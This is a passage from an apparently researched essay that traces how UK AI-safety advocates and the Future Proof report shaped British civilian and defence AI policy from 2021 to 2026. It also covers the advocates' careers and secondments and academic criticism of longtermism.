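The government had said that by the end of 2021 it would publish a detailed plan for carrying out the strategy. It published the plan, *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022), on 18 July 2022. The six months allowed for setting up horizon scanning had run out that March.

The Action Plan omits the strategy's promises that were closest to *Future Proof*. It does not mention AGI, the assessment of long-term safety, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk. Ministers did report progress on several other promises from the same chapter, including a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms, a roadmap for checking that AI systems are trustworthy and a pilot of an AI Standards Hub. They had also brought into force new powers to block company takeovers that threatened national security, which the AGI passage had mentioned as a way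 of dealing with "potentially concerning actors".

Ministers returned to measurement, but the new figures they promised would cover "the size and scale of the UK's AI sector", which was the sense of monitoring from the council's March 2021 meeting. The AI Council (2022) had discussed a draft of the plan in April, when members asked for the reasoning behind the indicators to be published and for more on uses of AI such as education. The plan also offered £35 million to help businesses adopt AI. *Future Proof* had proposed the same amount each year for computing.

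Secrecy could account for one of the two missing actions, since work on catastrophic risk with the intelligence agencies would probably not appear in a public progress report. But ministers had no obvious reason to hide a review of how many civil servants understood AI, or a small team reading published research.

The choice of the Office for AI may have been part of the problem. Its mission, according to the UK government website, was "to drive responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies". A team responsible for increasing the use of AI could also study the dangers of AGI, but was unlikely to prioritise that work when time was short, and the strategy had just given it dozens of other things to coordinate.

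The government published its first proposals for regulation alongside the Action Plan. Digital Watch's *UK government issues AI action plan and outlines AI regulatory approaches* reports that regulators would concentrate on real risks, apply principles that had no legal force at first, and prefer guidance and voluntary measures. This was a sensible way to avoid burdening a hospital that wanted to use AI to read scans, but it suited AGI poorly because nobody can show a regulator that the risk is real before somebody has built the system, and no existing regulator was responsible for AGI.

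### The white paper and the Future of Compute Review

In the strategy, the government had promised a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, for early 2022. It postponed the white paper to the end of that year in the Action Plan and published it in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a discussion that GovAI organised with the think tank Demos, lists the white paper as the next highlight of British AI policy after the 2021 strategy and includes nothing from 2022.

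The white paper kept the previous year's approach. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields, and the government would not immediately make this a legal duty. The paper also proposed that a central team of officials support the regulators by assessing AI risks across the economy, keeping a register of them and looking out for new ones. It gave existential risk from AGI as an example of the unlikely but very damaging risks this team should consider.

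The white paper was the first visible follow-up to the 2021 passage. In it, the government again promised to assess long-term risks and to look ahead, which suggests that it had done little of either in the intervening eighteen months. The white paper still gave no one the power to stop a developer from doing something dangerous. But its proposals for a central team improved on the 2021 passage because they described what the team would do.

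The proposal on computing made more progress, through the strategy's chapter on investment. That chapter promised a review of the computing capacity Britain needed for "AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment". The culture department launched it in 2022 as the Future of Compute Review, and the Alan Turing Institute led a study of researchers' needs to feed into it. The review reported in March 2023 and recommended a large public computing facility for AI. The government agreed to pay for one the same month and called it the AI Research Resource.

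*Future Proof* had asked for something similar, but so had many others. University researchers wanted it, as did ministers, who saw other countries building the same thing. Ord and colleagues had described computing as important for British scientific and economic leadership as well as for safety. The broader appeal helped their argument but makes their contribution nearly impossible to separate from everyone else's.

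### The complaint about expertise in 2023

In June 2023 Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to a report on AI. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for major changes in how the government was organised, drew on expertise and received advice, warning that "incrementalism will not be enough". Its recommendations, as listed on the Tony Blair Institute's website, include sharpening the Office for AI, dissolving the AI Council and having a new Foundation Model Taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister.

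Two years earlier, *Future Proof* had said that technical expertise in AI was "sorely lacking" across the government, and ministers had responded by promising to evaluate it. Any evaluation that followed had not fixed the problem. Blair and Hague were not neutral, since they had their own reasons to call for drastic reform. But they had no stake in *Future Proof*, so their agreement with its diagnosis lends it some support.

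The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June, with AI safety research on the agenda. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), members thought that Britain should try to influence AI technologies before companies released them. The government then invited members to stay on as individual advisers. It later absorbed the Office for AI into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and dropped the office's name, explaining that AI had become central to the whole department's work.

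### What exists in 2026

By 2026 the government had some version of all three things that *Future Proof* had proposed for tracking, expertise and computing, but on a far larger scale.

The AI Security Institute does most of the tracking by testing the most advanced models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for signs that people could lose control of them. Testing unreleased models goes well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. The institute has also done more than any other body to bring technical experts into government, by hiring AI researchers directly instead of placing a few specialists in existing departments.

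The AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million, after ChatGPT had made AI hard to ignore. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss the risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November, and took its present name in 2025. The Office for AI's promised assessment is not part of this history. If it had produced a working team by 2022, ministers would presumably have expanded that team when they wanted answers quickly, rather than starting a new one and recruiting from outside.

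The 2021 passage may still have helped a little. Officials who wanted to work on AGI could cite an agreed government position to justify spending time on it. Sceptical colleagues would also have found it harder to dismiss the idea as science fiction in 2023, since ministers had signed a document that addressed that objection. No official has publicly described using the passage this way, so the benefit is only plausible.

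The advocates could still have contributed to a policy that originated in 2023. In August that year, CLTR and the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. Jess Whittlestone, who had helped write *Future Proof*'s AI chapter, had moved to CLTR by then, and TIME reported that she spent much of her time advising British officials on AI policy in the run-up to the summit. The advocates had ideas and contacts ready when ministers became interested, which may have been a bigger achievement than changing policy in 2021 would have been.

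The science department's AI risk register matches the white paper's proposal more closely than it does anything in the 2021 strategy, although the government promised in both documents to assess long-term risks.

Only the computing can be traced continuously back to September 2021. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report says that the AI Research Resource gives free computing to researchers, businesses and start-ups, and the government counts Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, among its achievements. But the commitment to computing came from the strategy's chapter on investment, and the facility serves many purposes besides the safety research and socially useful projects for which *Future Proof* had recommended providing computing.

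## The defence recommendations and the Defence AI Strategy

Three of the proposals in *Future Proof*'s AI chapter were aimed at the Ministry of Defence, which wrote its own AI policy. They asked the ministry to keep AI out of nuclear command, stress-test AI systems throughout their lives, and bring its definition of lethal autonomous weapons closer to those of other countries. The ministry published two documents on 15 June 2022, just over a year after *Future Proof*. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is mainly a plan for the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* contains ethical principles for military AI and, in an annex, the British position on autonomous weapons.

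### What CLTR claimed

There is better evidence of CLTR's involvement in the defence strategy than of anyone's involvement in the AGI passage of the civilian strategy. A week after the defence strategy was published, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in their piece *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and had been working with the ministry on the structures and practices it would need to reduce the risks of military AI. All seven worked at CLTR, CSER or GovAI, and two, Jess Whittlestone and Markus Anderljung, had contributed to *Future Proof*'s AI chapter. This is their own account, but the ministry could easily have contradicted a false claim, and they hoped to keep working with it.

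Founders Pledge later told donors that the ministry had adopted "many of CLTR's recommendations", citing only this account. In it, Whittlestone and colleagues made the more cautious claim that four commitments "reflect our recommendations", which would be true even if the ministry had reached them alone. They did not say what the drafts contained before they commented, or which changes they requested.

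| Commitment CLTR welcomed | The ministry's words | Nearest proposal in *Future Proof* |
|---|---|---|
| Take a broad view of the risks | Consider "extreme and even existential risks" | None, though the report called non-aligned human-level AI an extreme risk |
| Build strong safety processes | "Clear frameworks" for finding safety, legal and ethical problems early | Stress-testing |
| Lead internationally | Promote "a common vision" for safe and ethical military AI | International leadership on nuclear command and autonomous weapons |
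| Improve testing | "Pioneer and champion innovative approaches" | Stress-testing |

CLTR's list does not include the nuclear proposal or the new definition of autonomous weapons, though a donor who had read *Future Proof* and then the Founders Pledge profile could easily have assumed that it did.

Of these four commitments, the mention of existential risk is the most likely place for CLTR to have changed the text. Almost any adviser might have suggested the other three, but a defence ministry had little reason to bring up existential risk in 2022 unless somebody raised it, and CLTR is the obvious candidate. However, a drafter could have taken the idea from the National AI Strategy without any help. In that strategy, published nine months earlier, the government had promised to work with defence officials on catastrophic risks, and the ministry described its own strategy as a key part of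 the national one.

The ministry did not say who would consider these risks or how. Whittlestone and colleagues noticed this omission, suggested an advisory panel on catastrophic risks from military AI, and offered to support it. They also recommended the "three lines" model of risk management that Ord had taken to the Lords. In 2024 the ministry said it was working with the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from the most advanced systems. The government had set up the institute after ChatGPT's release, so this work probably did not result from the sentence CLTR had welcomed.

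### Nuclear command

The UK Ministry of Defence promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording left open the option of using AI in nuclear command, which *Future Proof* had asked it to rule out. Officials accepted that AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but they thought it might also help leaders make better-informed decisions and avoid miscalculation.

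Six weeks later Britain joined France and the United States in a somewhat stronger promise. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the important addition because it covers the stage at which officers judge whether a signal is really an attack, when a machine's false warning would do its damage. But the governments did not say how much involvement they meant, and an officer who reads an AI system's assessment and passes it up the chain of command is also "involved".

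American policy explains these promises better than CLTR's advice does. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had advised the US government to affirm human authorisation and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The British ministry did nearly the same, affirming human control and then encouraging other nuclear states to make "a similar commitment". *Future Proof* had quoted the American advice in a footnote, so an official might have found it there, but the ministry works so closely with the Pentagon that it hardly needed CLTR to learn of it. The three governments also described human control as "long-standing policy". If that was accurate, CLTR made almost no difference to the British promise, and it has not claimed otherwise.

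In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, which was essentially what *Future Proof* had proposed. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, the UK Ministry of Defence (2024) repeated its 2022 promise but did not say whether it favoured a prohibition.

The proposal therefore failed, although the government never explicitly rejected it. *Future Proof* also asked for a promise not to conduct cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems. Neither the strategy's section on nuclear weapons nor the joint paper contains such a promise.

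Britain's position seems to have changed little by 2026. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the Arms Control Association reviewed in July 2026, lists no British step since 2024, when Britain endorsed the outcome of a summit in South Korea on military AI. That outcome repeated the wording of the joint paper. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have now affirmed some version of the principle Britain was promoting, human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But the association finds no agreed limits on how AI may assist nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on enforcing the principle.

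The United States has continued to use AI in this area while promising human control. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp mention its use in the cybersecurity of American nuclear command systems. This example suggests a weakness in *Future Proof*'s proposal, since a promise to keep all AI out would forbid software that could help prevent an accident by spotting an intruder in a command network. A ban only on using AI to detect nuclear attacks and recommend responses would have been easier to defend, although it would have been difficult to keep the exceptions from growing.

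### Stress-testing

The UK Ministry of Defence adopted part of the stress-testing proposal. In its strategy, it promised rules for testing and certifying AI that would reflect the importance of "appropriate testing through the lifetime of systems", since a system may keep learning after the armed forces start using it. Under the ethical principles in the policy statement, officials must regularly review and test whether AI systems still perform as expected. The ministry also told suppliers that they would remain accountable for a system throughout its life, including under "periodic stress testing".

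The strategy's section on testing sets no timetable for tests at each stage, and it doesn't mention the friendly hackers or military exercises that Ord and colleagues had wanted. The ministry did plan new live and virtual test facilities and a joint centre to protect its AI against attack. These could have served some of the same purposes.

The larger omission was an incentive to find faults, which *Future Proof* had insisted on. The ministry expected suppliers to prove that their products met its standards and to disclose any limitations, but a company that wants a contract has a reason to test its product leniently. The Defence Safety Authority, a regulator inside the ministry that provides independent assurance, would help write the testing rules. This gave some protection, but the plan did not give anyone the specific job of trying to make the products fail.

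The list of expectations for suppliers is also the best sign of CLTR's influence on this subject. Suppliers are expected to follow research on technical AI safety and interpretability (the study of how an AI system reaches its answers) and to admit how uncertain they are about their own systems. These expectations seem more typical of an AI safety researcher than a procurement officer. Whittlestone and colleagues specifically praised the list, and one of them may well have suggested some of it.

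The ministry had much other advice, however. It wrote the ethical principles with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, according to the centre's post *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The UK Ministry of Defence said the principles came from more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. Counting back from June 2022, the consultation must have begun by about December 2020, six months before *Future Proof* came out. The US Department of Defense had adopted its own AI principles in February 2020, which the British ministry publicly welcomed. Those principles already called for testing across a system's entire life.

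The ministry also had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of 15 people, including the chair of the AI Council, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and several professors of ethics or law. None represented CLTR, CSER, FHI or GovAI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) credits the panel with helping to shape both the ethical principles and the strategy. The panel's influence is a good explanation for the principle that AI should be reliable, but a weaker one for the detailed testing rules, because the ministry stated in 2022 that the panel had not been involved in its policy on AI safety.

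Britain would probably have promised some form of lifetime testing even without CLTR, given the American principles and the consultation already under way, but CLTR may have made the promise more demanding. CLTR was not satisfied with the result, since it wanted the ministry to re-examine its existing safety rules and feared that pressure to deploy AI "at pace" would leave too little time for testing.

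Ministers made some further progress on this after 2022. In their 2024 reply to the Lords, they agreed that military AI needed rigorous testing and said they would review their standards. They noted that a system might need retesting if the armed forces retrained it or used it in new conditions. The ministry has since published *Dependable AI in Defence*, an internal rulebook meant to turn the 2022 principles into procedures and assign responsibility for them. After Britain agreed new military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States, War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urged the government to invest in safeguards "such as mandatory testing".

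### Autonomous weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence refused to adopt another definition of autonomous weapons, but it moved away from the one that *Future Proof* had criticised, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent". In its 2022 annex, the ministry described autonomy as "deciding and acting to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", which a much simpler machine can do.

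The ministry then said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It opposed weapons that would choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Such involvement could mean supervising the weapon as it operates, or only setting its limits beforehand. For example, the ministry said, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles might need a defensive system that opens fire faster than a human can react.

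The Lords committee complained in 2023 that Britain now had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once switched on, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. This would include a system that shot down crewed aircraft in this way, even though the ministry could say that people controlled it because they had decided when and where to switch it on. The committee also proposed a separate category for partly autonomous weapons.

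The government declined to adopt any definition "at this time". It replied that people in the international debate tended to treat an official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning the weapons it described. Ministers thought this would threaten British interests, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because hostile states would encourage such limits while ignoring them. They also objected that a definition based on a weapon's capabilities might cover one whose operators never let it act alone.

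This last objection has some merit, since the same missile may be more or less autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. The fear that a definition would commit the government to a ban is less persuasive, because the US Department of Defense has had a definition since 2012 without giving these weapons up. US policy explains the nuclear promise well, but it can't explain this refusal, since the US has a definition. The ethics panel can't explain it either, because it had no part in the ministry's policy on autonomous weapons. The ministry probably refused for the reason it gave, which was to keep its "freedom of action" to develop weapons it considered lawful.

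*Future Proof* had argued that Britain's unusual definition made it harder to talk to other governments. Having no definition seems to have been less of an obstacle. In 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons, joined 51 other states in a statement on them, and agreed to a mandate for United Nations talks on what an international agreement might contain. But by then the ministry had stopped describing autonomy in the old way, so Ord and colleagues may well have been right about the harm the old definition did.

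The government does not appear to have changed its answer since 2024, though the subject has become more urgent. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, apparently the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. The definition Britain was using in 2021 required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent". Nothing suggests that the drone did, so it would probably not have counted as autonomous.

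## Advisers, former officials and secondments

CLTR could comment on drafts of the defence strategy only because somebody at the Ministry of Defence chose to share them. Advocates can gain this kind of access when a former official knows which team is writing a document, a department asks an academic for advice, or a researcher works inside government for a few months. Such access is hard to study because departments publish the outside meetings of only ministers and their most senior officials, and the people who draft a strategy usually rank below them. Much of the evidence is in biographies that the advocates or their employers wrote, and these seldom give dates.

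### Former officials

Angus Mercer of CLTR had worked in both lobbying and government. According to the biography CSER published with the report by Ord and colleagues, he trained as a lawyer and helped to manage a London public affairs consultancy, whose clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He then joined the Department for International Development, where he was Head of External Affairs and also a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office.

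Officials in a minister's private office control which papers the minister sees, so Mercer would have learned there how short a brief has to be and who must approve it. His contacts were probably less useful than this knowledge, because his department had no responsibility for AI or domestic emergencies, and the government merged it into the Foreign Office in September 2020. Sophie Dannreuther's time as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office was more directly useful, since that department compiled the National Security Risk Assessment. However, Ord and colleagues don't say when she was there or what she worked on.

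Sam Hilton's career is better documented. APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* describes five years as a civil service policy adviser, during which he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy. He also worked on financial stability at the Treasury, where he prepared the 2016 amendments to banking legislation. Both jobs dealt with rare disasters that the state requires private companies to prepare for, and his later proposals take a similar approach. He modelled his proposed AI regulator on the nuclear regulator, and his time at the Treasury may be why he wanted a Chief Risk Officer, a post that banks already had. His colleague Caroline Baylon had researched cyber weapons for the Foreign Office and led work on cyber threats to nuclear sites and satellites at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute.

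A background in government shaped what the advocates asked for and which people they could approach. It probably also helped Hilton and Baylon get interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants for their paper on risk management, because officials tend to speak more freely to someone who has done their job.

The daily work was largely administrative. In the comments on the first impact report of the APPG for Future Generations, a reader asked what sort of person could run such a group. Hilton replied that it was "more like being a PA but with a direction setting function". He mostly sent emails, booked rooms and invited speakers, while his allies in Parliament did the meetings and television appearances. The main skill was researching people well enough to know what to send them or their staff. The secretariat estimated that it spent 10% of its time on general networking, or about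 six weeks' work in fifteen months.

The advocates also divided the work, with the secretariat campaigning in Parliament for better risk management and Alpenglow, as CLTR was then called, helping with "government engagement". The secretariat in turn advised Alpenglow, CSER staff and some civil servants.

In June 2020 the secretariat surveyed its contacts, and 18 people from 12 organisations said that the group or Hilton had helped their work. The organisations included the British civil service and the government of Gibraltar, but six were effective altruist or existential-risk bodies, including FHI, CSER and Alpenglow, so much of the network consisted of advocates helping one another. The secretariat gave no breakdown of the 18 people, so it is unclear how many were officials.

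### Toby Ord's advice

Toby Ord's biography in *Future Proof* doesn't give the dates or subjects of his advice to Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. "Advised" could mean anything from a single conversation to months of regular work.

Only his work for the Government Office for Science has a clear date. The office published the first annual report of Sir Mark Walport, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, on 19 November 2014 (Oxford Martin School, 2014). The report was about innovation and risk, and two FHI researchers, Beckstead and Ord (2014), wrote Chapter 10, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. According to a notice from FHI, they described the dangers of AI, biotechnology and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate) and set out an ethical framework for judging existential risk.

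The chapter put the longtermists' case on AI into an official publication almost seven years before the National AI Strategy mentioned AGI. The office printed a disclaimer that the contributions did not represent government policy, and nothing that happened later suggests that the contributions changed that policy. Officials could read about existential risk from AI in 2014, so it is hard to believe that ministers neglected the subject only because nobody had told them about it. Some readers may have remembered the chapter when they reached more senior posts, but none has said so in public.

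By contrast, the content of Ord's 2020 written evidence to the Lords is on record in detail, including the salaries, and the peers had invited anyone to submit evidence. His advice to Number 10 and the Cabinet Office may have mattered more than either document, or it may have been only a short conversation about pandemics. The advice is undated, so it is unclear whether he gave it before or after CLTR was founded.

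### Markus Anderljung at the Cabinet Office

In a secondment, a researcher's employer lends them to a government department, where they can read drafts, attend internal meetings and hear objections that officials would not put in a letter. This gives them more access than a meeting would, but they work for the department and must keep its confidences, so they may be unable to say afterwards what they changed.

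Markus Anderljung, who contributed to *Future Proof*'s AI chapter, was seconded to the Cabinet Office. His GovAI profile gives his title there as Senior AI Policy Specialist and his subject as "the UK's regulatory approach to AI". His profiles at two American organisations, the Knight First Amendment Institute and CNAS, give the same title and subject in nearly the same words, so all three probably come from one text that he or GovAI supplied. None of the profiles gives dates for the secondment.

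Judging by its subject, his secondment most likely fell between the National AI Strategy of September 2021 and the white paper of March 2023, when the government was working out how to regulate AI. *Future Proof* listed him as a project manager at GovAI in June 2021. This is consistent with those dates but doesn't confirm them, because people on secondment usually keep their old employer.

If this dating is right, Anderljung arrived too late to write the strategy's passage on AGI. He could have influenced the regulatory proposals of July 2022 or, more plausibly, the white paper, which mentioned existential risk from AGI. But the Office for AI, which led this policy, sat outside the Cabinet Office, so he would have been advising from another department. Nobody has published evidence that he wrote or changed any particular sentence.

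Organisations outside the longtermist movement also seconded staff to government. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both sent senior staff to the science department, which makes AI policy. The AI company Faculty had also placed someone there. In one case the Blair institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to the department to do their old job. GovAI's presence was modest by comparison, at one AI specialist.

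People have also moved from government to advocacy organisations. John Lidiard, a former government adviser on digital technology who supported the AI Security Institute's tests for misuse, now researches British AI policy at GovAI, according to the centre. Such moves keep a research centre's knowledge of how officials work up to date, because what its existing former officials know becomes dated.

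### Ord in Boris Johnson's speech

On 22 September 2021, the day the National AI Strategy came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, 2021). Johnson said that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. If a species lived as long as a person, he said, humanity would be sixteen, which in Ord's words is "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

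Johnson quoted *Future Proof*'s lead author in a speech about climate change, a subject that the report had deliberately left aside. Johnson wanted other governments to make commitments on coal, cars, money and trees before the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow that November, and UN News (2021) reported the speech in those terms. He mentioned AI once, as something that start-ups were using to produce more food.

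Johnson's quotation from Ord was prepared in advance. The National printed it before he spoke, in *Boris Johnson to tell world to grow up on climate change* (2021), from text that his office must have given to journalists. Somebody in or near Number 10 had therefore read Ord, or at least come across the line, and thought it worth using. That person could have found it in *The Precipice* without meeting Ord.

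The quotation shows that longtermist thinking about humanity's future had become respectable enough for a Conservative prime minister to use in front of the world's governments. It is very weak evidence of influence on AI policy, since Johnson would have made the same requests without it. Penny Mordaunt had come much closer to what the advocates wanted two months earlier, when she told officials in a speech to follow FHI's work on AI and other dangers.

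### The letter to party leaders in 2019

Before the December 2019 election, FHI and CSER researchers sent a letter to party leaders and manifesto drafters, partly to work out how researchers should approach Number 10, "if at all". The letter had no visible effect. The APPG for Future Generations said that a last-minute veto of "this plan" affected the effort.

The secretariat did not publish who had objected or why, and shared its full account only on request. The words "if at all" suggest that some people involved thought an approach might do harm. They had reason to be careful, because academics who write to politicians during a campaign can look partisan, and a group that makes a poor first impression on Number 10 may not get another meeting for years.

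Even without the veto, the letter would have been unlikely to succeed. The parties had about six weeks between the decision to hold an election and the vote, and many charities and trade bodies wanted something in a manifesto. A letter to a party leader goes to a correspondence team, whereas a former official might have known which adviser was writing the page on national security and contacted them directly.

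The Labour and Green manifestos promised a Future Generations Bill, though neither party won the election. The secretariat described the promises as "independent of us" but also said it expected that the APPG had contributed. Lord Bird had been campaigning for such a bill under his own name, which is probably enough to explain the promises.

### Where the people went after 2022

Jade Leung, another contributor to *Future Proof*'s AI chapter, rose furthest in government. GovAI's *Jade Leung* records that she helped found GovAI at Oxford and led its research and partnerships. She joined CLTR's board in 2020 and worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the government's new AI Safety Institute.

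In August 2025 Keir Starmer appointed Jade Leung as his AI adviser, replacing Matt Clifford. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she kept her post at the institute and answered to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), gave her the task of helping Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. Hilton had used the same term in his 2019 notes, when few people outside AI safety would have recognised it. The notice also tied the job closely to economic growth, and her role as an adviser was to serve the government's priorities rather than those of her former colleagues.

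Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. It also credited her with "a leading role" in establishing the institute. That claim is specific and fits the dates of her career, although departing advisers can expect some praise.

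Andy Burnham launched the AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce, soon after he became Prime Minister in July 2026. Lord Vallance, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it, according to Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott is the civil servant in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the AI Security Institute's directors in November 2026. None of these four was among *Future Proof*'s eleven authors. Number 10 was still looking for Leung's successor in late October. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the new adviser would prepare for AI's effects on jobs as well as advise on the most advanced systems.

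Other advocates worked on policy from outside government. Jess Whittlestone, at CLTR, advised officials before the Bletchley summit. Anderljung became GovAI's director of policy and research and helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He has also kept working on British policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) judges Britain less cautious than the European Union in regulating AI but more willing than the United States to address its risks. According to GovAI's annual report, which gives no number, some alumni of its training programmes joined the AI Security Institute in 2025.

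### Early contacts or later demand?

Leung was on CLTR's board in 2020 and at Number 10 in 2025, but her qualifications explain her government career more simply than the early contacts do. In 2023 the government wanted to test the most advanced AI models, and she had a doctorate in AI governance and had just spent two years at OpenAI. She would have been a strong candidate even if *Future Proof* had never existed. Markson and Tech.eu both introduced her as a former OpenAI employee.

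The timing also points to demand. If contacts had been enough, the advocates should have won posts or programmes while the contacts were fresh, but Anderljung's secondment is the only one on record that may date from before 2023. Ministers then moved very fast. Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar, asked "What's the rush" about the new taskforce and observed that the biggest developments were happening outside the system of existing regulators that the white paper had just proposed. The government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about a job Sunak took after leaving office, describes AI as "a significant priority" of his time as Prime Minister. The taskforce came nine years after Ord and Nick Beckstead had made their case in a government publication.

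However, a government that wants AI specialists quickly can hire only people who already know the subject, and Oxford and Cambridge had spent years paying people to study it when few other employers did. GovAI's main contribution was probably to give Leung and others somewhere to learn the subject, which would have been useful to the government even if none of them had met an official before 2023.

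Burnham's first months in office were a rough test of what an adviser can do without such demand. Leung was already in Number 10 when he arrived, but AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at first, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This is a journalist's impression, and he did set up the AI Taskforce within weeks, though its press release was mainly about using AI to improve government. He turned his attention to the dangers in late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning from the AI Security Institute, but by then Leung had left her post as his adviser.

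10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Burnham's response. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. He also had the institute publish its warning, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The attack would have alarmed any prime minister, but without the institute Burnham might have treated it only as a computer security failure. Leung had helped to build the institute, which may have influenced Burnham more than her year as an adviser in Downing Street did.

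## What critics said, and the replies

By the end of 2021, the prime minister had quoted Toby Ord at the United Nations and a government strategy had mentioned AGI. Two researchers at the advocates' own university centres published a paper arguing that it was dangerous for so few people to have this much influence.

Critics wrote mainly in two periods. In 2021 and 2022, many were academics, some from inside the field, who objected to longtermism as a philosophy and to how few people shaped the policies that followed from it. After the British government took up AI safety in 2023, campaigners complained about technology companies and the neglect of harm AI was already causing. These later critics usually wrote about the Bletchley Park summit, the new taskforce or American donors, so only some of their criticism applies to the British advocacy of 2019–2022.

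### Who decides which risks matter

The most detailed criticism from the earlier period is *Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER posted on 28 December 2021, less than four weeks after the Lords committee published its report. Cremer and Kemp supported the study of human extinction but objected to the "techno-utopian approach" that had dominated the field since Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s.

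This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists believe that people could live much better lives by moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so they think a world with more happy people is better. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should often determine what we do now.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of beliefs. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association whose respondents were 90% male. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry about relying on it alone to choose which dangers everyone else must live with.

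Researchers make value judgments as soon as they define existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction. People who accept this will regard a permanent halt to technology as a disaster, but others may see it as a sensible precaution. Ord tried to avoid the dispute in *The Precipice* by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until the world was safe enough for a long collective discussion. Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers can't identify threats to that potential without already having some idea of what it is.

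These critics thought these values had reached British policy. They named CLTR as a channel from existential risk scholars to the government, and complained that *Future Proof* echoed Ord's preference for research into safe AI over delaying or stopping the technology. They wanted moratoria, surveys of citizens or transparency measures to be considered. They also noticed that the field was more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI, and suggested this was because AI, unlike risky experiments on pathogens, is central to the techno-utopian future.

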